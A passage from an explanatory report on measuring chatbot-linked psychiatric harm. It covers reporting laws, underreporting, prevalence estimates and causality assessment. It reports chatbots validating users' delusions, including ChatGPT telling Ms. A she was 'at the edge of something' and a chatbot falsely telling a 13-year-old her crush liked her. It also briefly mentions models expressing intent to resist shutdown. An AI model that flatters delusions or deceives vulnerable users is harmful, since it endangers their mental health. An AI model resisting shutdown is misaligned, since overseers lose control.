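Psychological harm to users is not on the list. The Secretary of Commerce could add other incidents involving serious harm to national security or public safety. An attack such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting might justify an addition, but one person's psychosis almost certainly would not.

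The bill's wording covers behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to" resist shutdown or evade oversight, which could produce an odd result in some delusional conversations. James, the Human Line moderator, had believed that he was rescuing a sentient ChatGPT from OpenAI. If a chatbot told a user that it wanted to escape, a literal reading might require the company to report the message, but the user's illness would remain outside the bill's scope.

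The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). A broader draft law from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026).

The table shows how each US measure would treat an adult who became delusional and went into hospital without ever mentioning suicide.

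| Measure | Status | What the company would report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Law; reports start July 2027 | Nothing, unless the chatbot had referred the person to a crisis service |
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Law; mechanisms start July 2027 and by January 2028 | Nothing, though a relative could complain to the Attorney General |
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Proposed | Possibly one more in an annual count |
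| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Nothing |

### "Digital adverse events"

To cover this case, a regulator would need a suitable definition. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes that term for unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated" with the use of digital systems, particularly chatbots. The outcomes can be cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric, so the term covers emotional dependence and social withdrawal as well as psychosis. The preprint proposes sorting events by the kind of problem, its presumed mechanism, its severity, the user's vulnerability and the system's features.

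This definition's main advantage is that it depends only on timing. A clinician could report a case without deciding whether the chatbot was responsible, as clinicians already do with drugs. The EU's definition of a serious incident and California's definition of harm both require a causal link, but nobody knows whether there is one when the report comes in.

But the proposal is far from a working system. It is so broad that relying too much on a chatbot's answers could count as an adverse event, and a regulator would have to decide how severe an event must be to require a report. Asking for the "presumed mechanism" also reintroduces a guess about causation. It would be better to leave that field empty until an assessor has seen the evidence. The two King's raters often disagreed about whether a report described delusions, so they would probably have disagreed even more about mechanisms.

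The preprint also introduces the term "digital psychopathovigilance" for the systematic study of such events. The idea is sensible, but few people outside psychiatry are likely to use the name.

Any such system would also have to keep reports about people separate from reports about risks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tests its categories on chatbots and self-harm using three composite narratives based on a warning from the American Psychological Association, OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. None describes an identifiable patient, so none would meet the first requirement for a drug report. They are useful warnings, but adding them to a database of individual cases would make its totals meaningless.

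### Should reporting be mandatory?

The best argument for a legal duty to report is the FDA's experience. If only 5% of drug reports reach the agency directly, a voluntary system for chatbots would probably miss most of what companies hear from their users. Chatbot companies also have information that families lack, and so far they have chosen what to publish and when.

A modest rule for chatbot companies could be based on the one for drugs. When a company learns that a user of any age has died, been hospitalised or suffered another serious harm after intensive use, it would have 15 days to report it to a regulator. The report would give the model, the dates and the hours of use, but not the user's name or the text of the conversations. The company would not have to accept that its chatbot was to blame.

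In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition of trade associations told lawmakers that the bill was an important step but that they opposed it unless it was amended. According to the Assembly committee, the coalition considered the bill's requirements too prescriptive and burdensome, and another group, the American Innovators Network, argued that they would be hardest on startups.

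These complaints concerned the whole bill, including its audits, and reporting alone should cost much less. The FDA's seven old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 per report. That excludes the reviewers' salaries and the manufacturers' own work, which presumably cost far more. But a company with few users would have few serious cases to report. Lawmakers could also give small companies more time. SB 1119, for example, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its audits until 2032.

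Finding the companies may be a bigger problem than paying for the system. The FDA knows from the approval process who makes each approved drug. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill, California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps worldwide and lists the number of operators in the state as unknown. A reporting law would at first work best for large companies such as OpenAI and Google.

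Over-reporting is a more serious concern. Very large numbers of people write to chatbots about suicide, and most won't attempt it. If companies had to report every such conversation, reviewers couldn't read them all, and the few that ended in death would be hard to find. The solution is to require reports of outcomes, such as a death or a hospital stay, and to collect figures on worrying conversations separately. Drug companies already separate urgent cases from those they can send in batches.

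A legal duty to report harm might also lead companies to scan private conversations more aggressively, and many users would object. Users who know about the scanning might stop confiding in a chatbot or, worse, hide suicidal thoughts from everyone. OpenAI already scans some conversations, and it scanned Adam Raine's, but a legal duty could make scanning more widespread and harder to refuse.

The drug rule suggests a reasonable limit on how far companies must look for cases. Manufacturers must review information that reaches them, but they don't have to search for patients who never contacted anyone. Chatbot companies could likewise be required to act on complaints, lawsuits, letters from doctors and whatever their existing safety systems find, but not to build new ones. However, a company could then reduce its reports by looking less carefully. The FDA's slides list the quality of a manufacturer's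 surveillance among the factors that affect how many reports it receives. Regulators would therefore have to avoid treating a high count as proof of a dangerous product, because more careful companies would tend to report more cases.

The last objection is that reports would help people sue. This concern is realistic, since the law firm Reed Smith has already published advice on what the FDA's real-time database means for litigators. A company that expects its report to be quoted in court will write as little as it can.

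Under the drug rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused the harm. Moran's bill goes much further and would keep reports out of civil and criminal cases against the company that filed them, exempt them from public records laws and bar governments from using them to regulate the company, although plaintiffs could still prove the same facts with other evidence. These protections may be necessary to persuade companies to disclose a stolen model or a dangerous capability. They would be poorly suited to reports of harm to users, because families already struggle to get the company's records and regulators would learn about a problem without being free to act on it. The drug rule's disclaimer is a better model for those reports, since it lets a company report a case without admitting fault and lets the family use the report.

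## Underreporting and the missing denominator

A legal duty to report would cover only the cases that someone brings to a company's attention, and many people who come to harm never tell anyone. According to Morrin and colleagues, raters found loss of insight in 40.5% of the 185 Human Line reports. Somebody eventually noticed the problem in all of those cases, so the data don't include people who lose insight, live alone and stay ill.

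A user who has been harmed may even tell the company that he is pleased. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and two outside institutions analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. A company that relied on such ratings would count some harmful conversations as successes.

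Some people don't report harm even after they recover, because they are ashamed or don't know where to report it, and many doctors don't ask about chatbots. Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, has treated psychosis for decades but only recently started asking his patients about chatbots, according to *AI and psychosis* (Gavin). He had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered. By December 2025, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at UCSF, had treated 15 people with what he considers AI-induced psychosis, according to *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025). Taylor and Sakata may see different kinds of patients or use different definitions, so we can't tell from their experiences how common such cases are.

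OpenAI has the messages even of users who die or never tell anyone about the harm. But at first its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### The 94% figure for medicines

Researchers can measure underreporting of drug side effects where someone has searched for them thoroughly, for example by following every patient on a ward. They then check how many of those side effects reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% in 19 studies of specific serious reactions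 to specific drugs.

Applying this to chatbots doesn't give a reliable total, because the result depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate. If people report 6% of cases, the 185 Human Line reports would represent about 3,100 cases. At 18% the total would be about 1,000, and at 2% it would be 9,250.

The true figure for chatbots could also lie outside that range. Medicines have official reporting forms, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. Even so, health professionals' knowledge and attitudes strongly affect whether they report harm, according to an earlier review cited in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023). Most clinicians have no training in reporting harm from chatbots and no official place to report it, so underreporting could well be worse than 94%. It could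 be much lower for a teenager's suicide that leads to a lawsuit.

Reporting rates vary widely even among severe skin reactions to drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off. Only 4% of the study's 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

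Multiplying by 17 has a more basic problem. The drug studies started from side effects that investigators had already identified. The chatbot reports include an unknown number of people who would have fallen ill anyway, and multiplying the reports would inflate the count of those cases too.

### When publicity brings in reports

*Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports caused by publicity or litigation rather than by more harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year come to harm and 2% of them report it. A documentary then raises that share to 6%. Reports rise from 20 to 60 a year, although the number of people harmed hasn't changed and 94% of them still don't report it.

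Reports about medicines can also rise for reasons that aren't clear from the count alone. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites figures showing that reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, and that serious events increased four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Drugs may have become more dangerous, people may have become more willing to report, or both.

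Chatbot reports are especially prone to this effect because so many people find the Human Line through the news. The project's total rose from 376 in April 2026 to almost 450 in June. A running total can only go up, so the rise is not evidence that harm was increasing.

Recording when the harm began, as well as when the report arrived, would help distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in reporting. If 60 reports arrive after a news story and most describe episodes from the year before, the story probably prompted people to report them. If most describe episodes that began that month, harm may have increased, although people also find recent events easier to date. Many of the King's reports have no date of onset, so this check would work for only some of them.

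### Why the counts are not rates

In the Danish search of psychiatric records, 38 of 53,974 patients (0.07%) had notes that mention possible harm from a chatbot. This would be the share of chatbot users harmed only if every patient had used a chatbot and staff had recorded every harm. The table shows how much the estimated share of users harmed depends on such assumptions. The assumptions in the second and third rows are invented.

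| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All patients used chatbots, and staff recorded every harm | 38 ÷ 53,974 | 0.07% |
| Half used chatbots, and staff recorded every harm | 38 ÷ 26,987 | 0.14% |
| Half used chatbots, and staff recorded one harm in ten | 380 ÷ 26,987 | 1.4% |
| Only patients with a chatbot in their notes used one | 38 ÷ 126 | 30% |

The last row is almost certainly far too high, since staff had more reason to write down chatbot use when it seemed to cause trouble. All the figures cover the search period of two years and nine months, so they are not yearly rates, and they apply only to psychiatric patients.

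*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reported on the Vanderbilt study, in which 28 of 215,712 patients (0.013%) had AI psychosis. In Denmark, delusions were the main problem for 11 patients (0.020%). The results are fairly close, but that could be because clinicians in both places seldom asked about chatbots. They are therefore better evidence that AI psychosis is rare in clinical notes than that it is rare among patients.

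Dividing reports by a product's users doesn't solve the problem either. The King's data include 126 reports about ChatGPT and seven about Claude. Mills Rodrigo puts ChatGPT's users at over 900 million a week and Claude's at an estimated 18 to 30 million. That works out at 0.14 reports per million users for ChatGPT and 0.23 to 0.39 for Claude, which makes Claude look about two or three times as dangerous. But these rates are too unreliable to guide a choice of chatbot, because seven reports are very few, the user numbers may not cover the same length of time, and Claude's users may be more likely to have heard of the project.

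### What OpenAI counts

Chatbot companies know how many users they have. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Schechner and Jargon calculated that this is 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users.

To get such an estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing what to look for, including psychosis, mania and milder signs such as isolated delusions. Its systems then flag conversations that seem to match. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases, which means trading *precision* (the share of flagged conversations that are worrying) for *recall* (the share of worrying conversations that are flagged), but it gives no figure for either.

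When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the system seldom makes them. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 weekly users really show these signs, and the system finds 24 of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 46 of the other 99,970, fewer than one in 2,000. It would then flag 70 people in 100,000, or 0.07%, but only about a third of them would be real cases. On those invented numbers, 192,000 of the 560,000 people would be correctly flagged. The system could also miss many people, since someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him may never mention it to ChatGPT.

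Even a perfect system would count existing cases along with new ones. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years could be among the 560,000 every week, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 could count that person 52 times. A flag also does not mean that ChatGPT did any harm, because it depends on signs of illness in the user, who may have been ill already and received a sensible reply.

OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Together with the figure for psychosis and mania, these add up to 0.37%, but some users are in more than one group, so the share in at least one group could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%. The figure for attachment corresponds to 1.2 million people, about twice as many as the figure for psychosis and mania,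 whereas case reports give the impression that psychosis and mania are more common.

The company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable. It does not seem to have published a newer estimate by early December 2026. In a later post about GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported safer replies in tests involving suicide and harm to others, but those tests did not measure how many users were in distress. Applying the old 0.07% to the 900 million users of 2026 gives 630,000 people, but this estimate assumes that neither the users nor the models' effect on them had changed.

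### What Anthropic counts

Sharma and colleagues took 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used a small model to remove those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". One scale was for *reality distortion potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead the user to form false beliefs.

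It rated about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) as severe on this scale. In some of them, Claude told users that they were prophets or treated technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy against them. But the definition of "severe" also covers fabricated information, so not all of these conversations involved a delusion.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who act on a false belief may never mention it to Claude.

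Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but that figure includes any "moderate" conversations that the model rated "severe". The "severe" group is so small that a few such errors could change its size considerably.

The Danish search, OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore all produced a figure of about 0.07%, which is a coincidence:

| Source | What it counts | Out of |
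|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Patients whose notes suggest possible harm | All psychiatric patients over 33 months |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All users active in one week |
| Anthropic | Conversations that could seriously distort beliefs | All sampled conversations in about one week |

Without these descriptions, a reader might think the three figures confirmed one another. Anthropic's figure can't be converted into a number of people, because the researchers analysed each conversation separately. One user could have had ten of the 1,140 conversations.

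Applying Anthropic's figure to other chatbots is also risky. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distortion. But about 40% of Claude's conversations are about software development. Under 1% of those had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could have a much higher rate.

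Outsiders can't check either company's figures against the original conversations. But Anthropic's researchers have published the instructions they gave the model, so the Stanford team could apply the same scales to its donated logs. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for a chatbot law in Washington State, told Mills Rodrigo he wished for "more data transparency from the big model companies". OpenAI could help by publishing how many of the users it flags each month are new and how many flags clinicians confirm.

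### How many cases to expect by coincidence

With hundreds of millions of users, some people will develop psychosis while using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect on mental health. A published incidence, meaning the rate of new cases, gives a rough idea of how many. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. For ChatGPT:

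expected new cases per year = 26.6 ÷ 100,000 × 800,000,000 ≈ 213,000

This is about 4,100 people a week. The calculation assumes that:

- each weekly user is one person, and the same 800 million people use ChatGPT all year;
- all of them are between 18 and 64;
- their risk matches the average in the pooled studies;
- ChatGPT neither raises nor lowers that risk;
- becoming ill does not make people start or stop using it.

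None of these is exactly true. The third may matter most, because 79% of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues found were done in Europe and the results varied widely. The margin of error around 26.6 runs from 22.0 to 31.7, but the differences between places are larger. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* gives rates from 15.8 in São Paulo to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India. At those rates, ChatGPT's users would have from 126,000 to 367,000 cases a year.

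Age could raise the number. In *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, a study of rural eastern England, half the patients were under 24 when they first came to a clinic. Gavin cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. So the people most likely to confide in a chatbot are also at an age when psychosis often begins.

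Subtracting the 213,000 from OpenAI's 560,000 doesn't give the harm that ChatGPT causes. The 213,000 is the number of first diagnoses in a year, while the 560,000 is the number of people with possible signs of illness in a week, many of whom may have been ill for years.

Most of the case reports involve intensive use, so a fairer comparison would include only heavy users. Nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. If they make up 1% of users, or 8 million people, about 2,100 of them would have a first psychotic episode each year even if chatbots had no effect. The Human Line had fewer than 450 stories after more than a year, and not all of those describe psychosis. So the number of stories alone does not show that heavy users become psychotic more often than other people.

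It doesn't show the opposite either. If only 6% of cases reach the project, 450 stories would represent 7,500 cases, well above what coincidence would produce. The conclusion depends almost entirely on guesses about the number of heavy users and the share of cases that people report.

Even a large effect on heavy users would be hard to see in national statistics. If heavy use doubled the risk of psychosis, those 8 million people would have about 2,100 extra cases a year, a rise of only 1% among all 800 million users. To detect it, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots less.

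### Estimating the total from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists of cases can sometimes show how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish are in the next.

Suppose that a city's hospitals list 60 people with AI-associated delusions and a support group lists 50, with ten people on both lists. The hospitals have found ten of the support group's 50 members, or 20%. If they have also found 20% of everyone else, their 60 patients are a fifth of the total, so there are 300 cases. In general:

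total cases ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of people on both. The lists include 100 different people, so about 200 are on neither.

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose a nurse tells patients about the support group and 15 more join. The group now has 65 members, of whom 25 are also on the hospitals' list, and the estimate falls to 60 × 65 ÷ 25 = 156. The true number is still 300, but the added overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

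Lost insight can instead inflate the estimate. If six of the original ten shared patients had refused to join the group because they didn't think they were ill, it would have 44 members, and only four would be on both lists. The estimate would then be 60 × 44 ÷ 4 = 660. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If names were missing and a researcher recognised only five of the original ten shared patients, the estimate would be 600.

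The King's reports and the Stanford logs are a bad pair of lists for this purpose because the Human Line Project supplied both teams. Suppose 12 of the 19 Stanford donors had also sent in one of the 185 reports. The formula would put total cases worldwide at about 293, which is fewer than the project has already collected. A hospital list and a support group's list from the same region would be a better pair, provided the hospital didn't send patients to the group. A third list from a separate source would help researchers check for links between the first two.

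### Comparing reports about different products

Drug regulators can look for signals of possible harm without knowing how many people take a drug. They use *disproportionality analysis* to check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug, compared with reports about other drugs.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, the review of 71 news articles, has enough data for an example:

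| Product | Articles about a death | Articles about other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 18 | 49 |

The *reporting ratio* compares the shares of articles that describe a death:

(8 ÷ 10) ÷ (31 ÷ 49) = 1.26

The *odds ratio* compares the number of deaths for every other outcome:

(8 ÷ 2) ÷ (31 ÷ 18) = 2.32

Both ratios are above 1, so deaths are more prominent in the coverage of Character.AI. The odds ratio is larger because odds grow quickly when most articles are about deaths. But with only ten articles, the usual 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.4 to 12, even if each article were about a different person. That range is compatible with no difference or with a large one in either direction. Several articles may be about the same death, which would make the uncertainty greater still.

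Age is an even bigger problem. All ten articles about Character.AI concern minors, and the press mostly covers minors when they have died. Of the review's 21 articles about minors, 19 describe a death. Subtracting the ten about Character.AI, eight of which describe a death, leaves 11 about ChatGPT, all of which describe a death. Among minors, the share of articles describing a death is therefore 80% for Character.AI and 100% for ChatGPT, so the reporting ratio falls from 1.26 to 0.8 and the apparent signal against Character.AI disappears.

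This doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous for teenagers, because neither ratio accounts for how many teenagers use each product without coming to harm. A product could also look safer because its users report more minor problems, which lowers the share of its reports that involve deaths. Disproportionality analysis is useful for deciding which products and harms to study first, but it needs a database of people with their ages recorded and duplicates removed.

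### Asking people about those they know

Surveys can find cases that never reached a doctor, a journalist or a support group. In 2025, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and published the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He did not tell readers the subject in advance, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part. He asked whether they or anyone close to them (family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends) had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, and they described 77 cases.

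Alexander assumed that each respondent had 150 such people, which makes 623,400 in all. Dividing by 77 gives one case in about 8,000 people, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year.

Alexander then sorted the 66 cases that respondents had described clearly enough. Six did not seem psychotic. Of the other 60, 19 people had already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other major risk factors, and 16 had picked up odd beliefs but otherwise stayed mostly normal. Only six seemed fully psychotic with no known history or risk factor. Since six is a tenth of 60, he put the rate under this stricter definition at one in 100,000 a year.

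To test the method, Alexander also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers gave rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that 150 was a reasonable guess, but these questions were easier to answer than the one about psychosis. Respondents know their friends' names, but people often hide a psychotic episode, and a respondent who hears about one may not know that a chatbot was involved. Alexander accepts that his estimate covers only cases that friends would notice.

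Some of his other assumptions are open to question. He treated the cases as one year's worth because chatbots had been popular for "a year or so", but ChatGPT was well over two years old. If the cases had built up over two and a half years, the yearly rate would be closer to one in 20,000. His readers are unusually interested in AI, and he thinks it is unclear whether that raises or lowers the estimate. The stricter estimate depends on six people, and chance alone could easily have made that three or ten. Nobody examined them, and a friend may not know about an earlier illness or drug use.

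Among 623,400 adults, about 166 would have a first episode of psychosis in a year even if chatbots played no part. If one in 28 of them had been using a chatbot heavily, and their friends blamed it, that would account for all of those six cases. The survey is therefore good evidence that severe cases with no earlier warning signs are uncommon, at least among people whose friends would notice, but it can't show that chatbots cause any of them.

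A stronger version of Alexander's survey would use a random sample of the public and replace the question about Michaels with one about friends who had been hospitalized with psychosis for any reason. Hospital records would give the true number. If respondents reported only a third of the expected hospitalizations, researchers could roughly estimate how many AI-associated cases they were missing.

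## Judging whether the chatbot caused the harm

Even a complete count of people who became psychotic while using a chatbot would not show how many of them would have fallen ill anyway. The UCSF psychiatrist Karthik Sarma sees at least three possibilities, according to López González. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of an illness that has already begun. It may bring on an illness in someone who would otherwise never have had one, as lack of sleep and some drugs can. Or it may make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or become more severe.

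The differences matter for prevention. If heavy use is only a symptom, taking the chatbot away will not stop the illness. If heavy use causes an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, taking the chatbot away in time prevents it. If heavy use only brings the illness on earlier, taking the chatbot away might delay a first episode from 19 to 22, which would still matter a great deal to someone at university. But all three can produce the same case report, in which a person with no diagnosis talks to a chatbot every night and is delusional a month later.

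### Four roles for the chatbot

The Vanderbilt researchers sorted their patients with a scheme that the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous devised with two co-authors, one of whom advises on patients' perspectives. Torous explained its four roles to the Harvard Gazette:

- **Catalyst:** the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone who has never had a psychotic illness.
- **Amplifier:** it worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history of psychosis or delusions.
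- **Co-author:** it helps to develop a story that encourages the user to do something risky. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin.
- **Object:** the delusion is about the chatbot, for example that it is conscious or persecuting the user.

Amplifier was the most common role at Vanderbilt, accounting for 18 of the 28 patients (64.3%), according to the abstract of *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. But 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes. Those cases don't fit Torous's definition of an amplifier unless the raters counted delusions from earlier in the same episode. On a strict reading, at most 39% of the patients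 could be amplifier cases, because only 11 had been psychotic before. Augustin and colleagues define the role more loosely, as worsening any existing psychiatric symptoms. Most of the Vanderbilt patients could meet that definition, because 25 had a history of psychiatric medication.

One chatbot can also have more than one role, because "object" describes what a delusion is about and "catalyst" describes how the illness began. Clinical notes are fairly good evidence that a chatbot was the object, since a patient who thinks ChatGPT is alive will often tell the doctor. They are much weaker evidence that it was a catalyst or an amplifier, because both labels depend on what would have happened without the chatbot.

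The catalyst role is especially hard to establish. Schizophrenia often begins with months of suspicion, poor sleep and withdrawal from friends before a diagnosis. Someone in that state might well turn to a chatbot for company, and a psychiatrist who first meets him in an emergency department has to reconstruct whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first. Torous thinks true catalyst cases could exist but are very rare. The three Vanderbilt cases are best understood as ones in which nobody found an earlier illness.

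### How drug safety judges a single case

Drug safety specialists face the same problem when a patient becomes ill after taking a medicine. One of their two most common methods is a ten-question questionnaire from Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. Answers add or subtract points, and an unknown or inapplicable answer scores 0. The drug is classed as a "definite" cause if the total is 9 or more, "probable" if it is 5 to 8, "possible" if it is 1 to 4, and "doubtful" if it is 0 or less.

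| Question (shortened) | Yes | No | In a chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 | 0 | Detailed reports exist, but they leave the cause open |
| Did the harm follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | A log dates the use, but delusions rarely have a clear first day |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | Treatment and better sleep often start at the same time |
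| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | The person may return to a different model |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Carries over fully, and the answer is usually yes |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No equivalent |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Hours can replace dose, but illness can increase the hours |
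| Had the person reacted this way before? | +1 | 0 | Carries over |
| Is there objective evidence of the harm? | +1 | 0 | A psychiatrist's examination counts |

Without the questions about placebo and blood levels, a chatbot can score at most 11 points instead of 13. A credible alternative cause, such as stimulant use or not sleeping, lowers the maximum to 8, which is too low for a verdict of "definite".

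The questionnaire made raters more consistent. When six doctors and pharmacists judged 63 published drug cases by the usual definitions, pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of them. With the questionnaire, they agreed on 83% to 92%. The question about alternative causes, which matters most for chatbots, still led to the most disagreement. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that raters could agree and still be wrong, because there was no independent standard to check them against.

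The scale has produced much lower agreement between reviewers elsewhere. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, cites a study in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected cases and agreed on only 45% of them, with a kappa of 0.17. It would be sensible to test the scale on a set of chatbot cases before relying on the totals.

The other common method is the WHO-UMC system, which the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed. It uses no points. As Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, explain, the assessor considers the timing, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped and restarted the drug, and then chooses one of six categories:

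- **Certain:** the timing fits, neither disease nor other drugs can explain the event, and stopping the drug had a plausible effect. The event must also be specific and well defined, and restarting the drug must have brought it back if such a test was necessary.
- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event.
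- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional:** the assessor is waiting for more information.
- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it.

Much depends on the assessor's overall judgment, and the published guidance is "intentionally non-explicit", according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*. The last category would be useful for chatbots because many anonymous reports to the FTC and the Human Line belong in it. Using it for them would be more honest than guessing at the cause.

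### Ms. A

Pierre and colleagues recorded enough detail to try both methods on the case of Ms. A, who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had already lost 36 hours of sleep while on call when she first opened GPT-4o. She was taking an antidepressant and 40 milligrams a day of methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder that can occasionally cause psychosis by itself. Her brother had died three years earlier, which explains what her delusion was about much better than why she became ill that week.

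The chat log contains evidence both for and against the chatbot having caused the harm. Ms. A herself first asked whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find", and she urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed online traces of him and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". A psychiatric hospital admitted her several hours later.

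The chatbot had nothing to do with Ms. A's first 36 hours without sleep, but she then spent another sleepless night talking to it. If the conversation kept her awake and the lack of sleep made her psychotic, the chatbot contributed to her illness. A rater who lists "sleep deprivation" only under other causes would miss this.

Her delusion returned after she went back to ChatGPT, but other changes make the relapse hard to count as a positive rechallenge. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she had slept badly because of air travel. GPT-5 had also replaced GPT-4o. She now also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone.

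Pierre and colleagues write that these later delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which supports the view that its role was coincidental. They conclude from the log that chatbots clearly helped the delusions form in the first episode. Augustin and colleagues write in their summary of the case that the patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotics and returning to the chatbot. They leave out the stimulant and the lost sleep, which makes the relapse look like stronger evidence against the chatbot than it is.

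### The 13-year-old

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after seven days of cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a low fever and a fast heartbeat, spoke rapidly, had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it, "like a replacement friend".

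Fever with confusion that comes and goes can be a sign of delirium or a brain infection, so doctors admitted her to a children's ward for extensive tests, which found no underlying physical disease. This makes a serious brain illness less likely, but how much less depends on which tests they did, and the published abstract does not list them. Aquilina still thinks the girl probably had a viral illness, which fits the normal results if the virus was an ordinary one.

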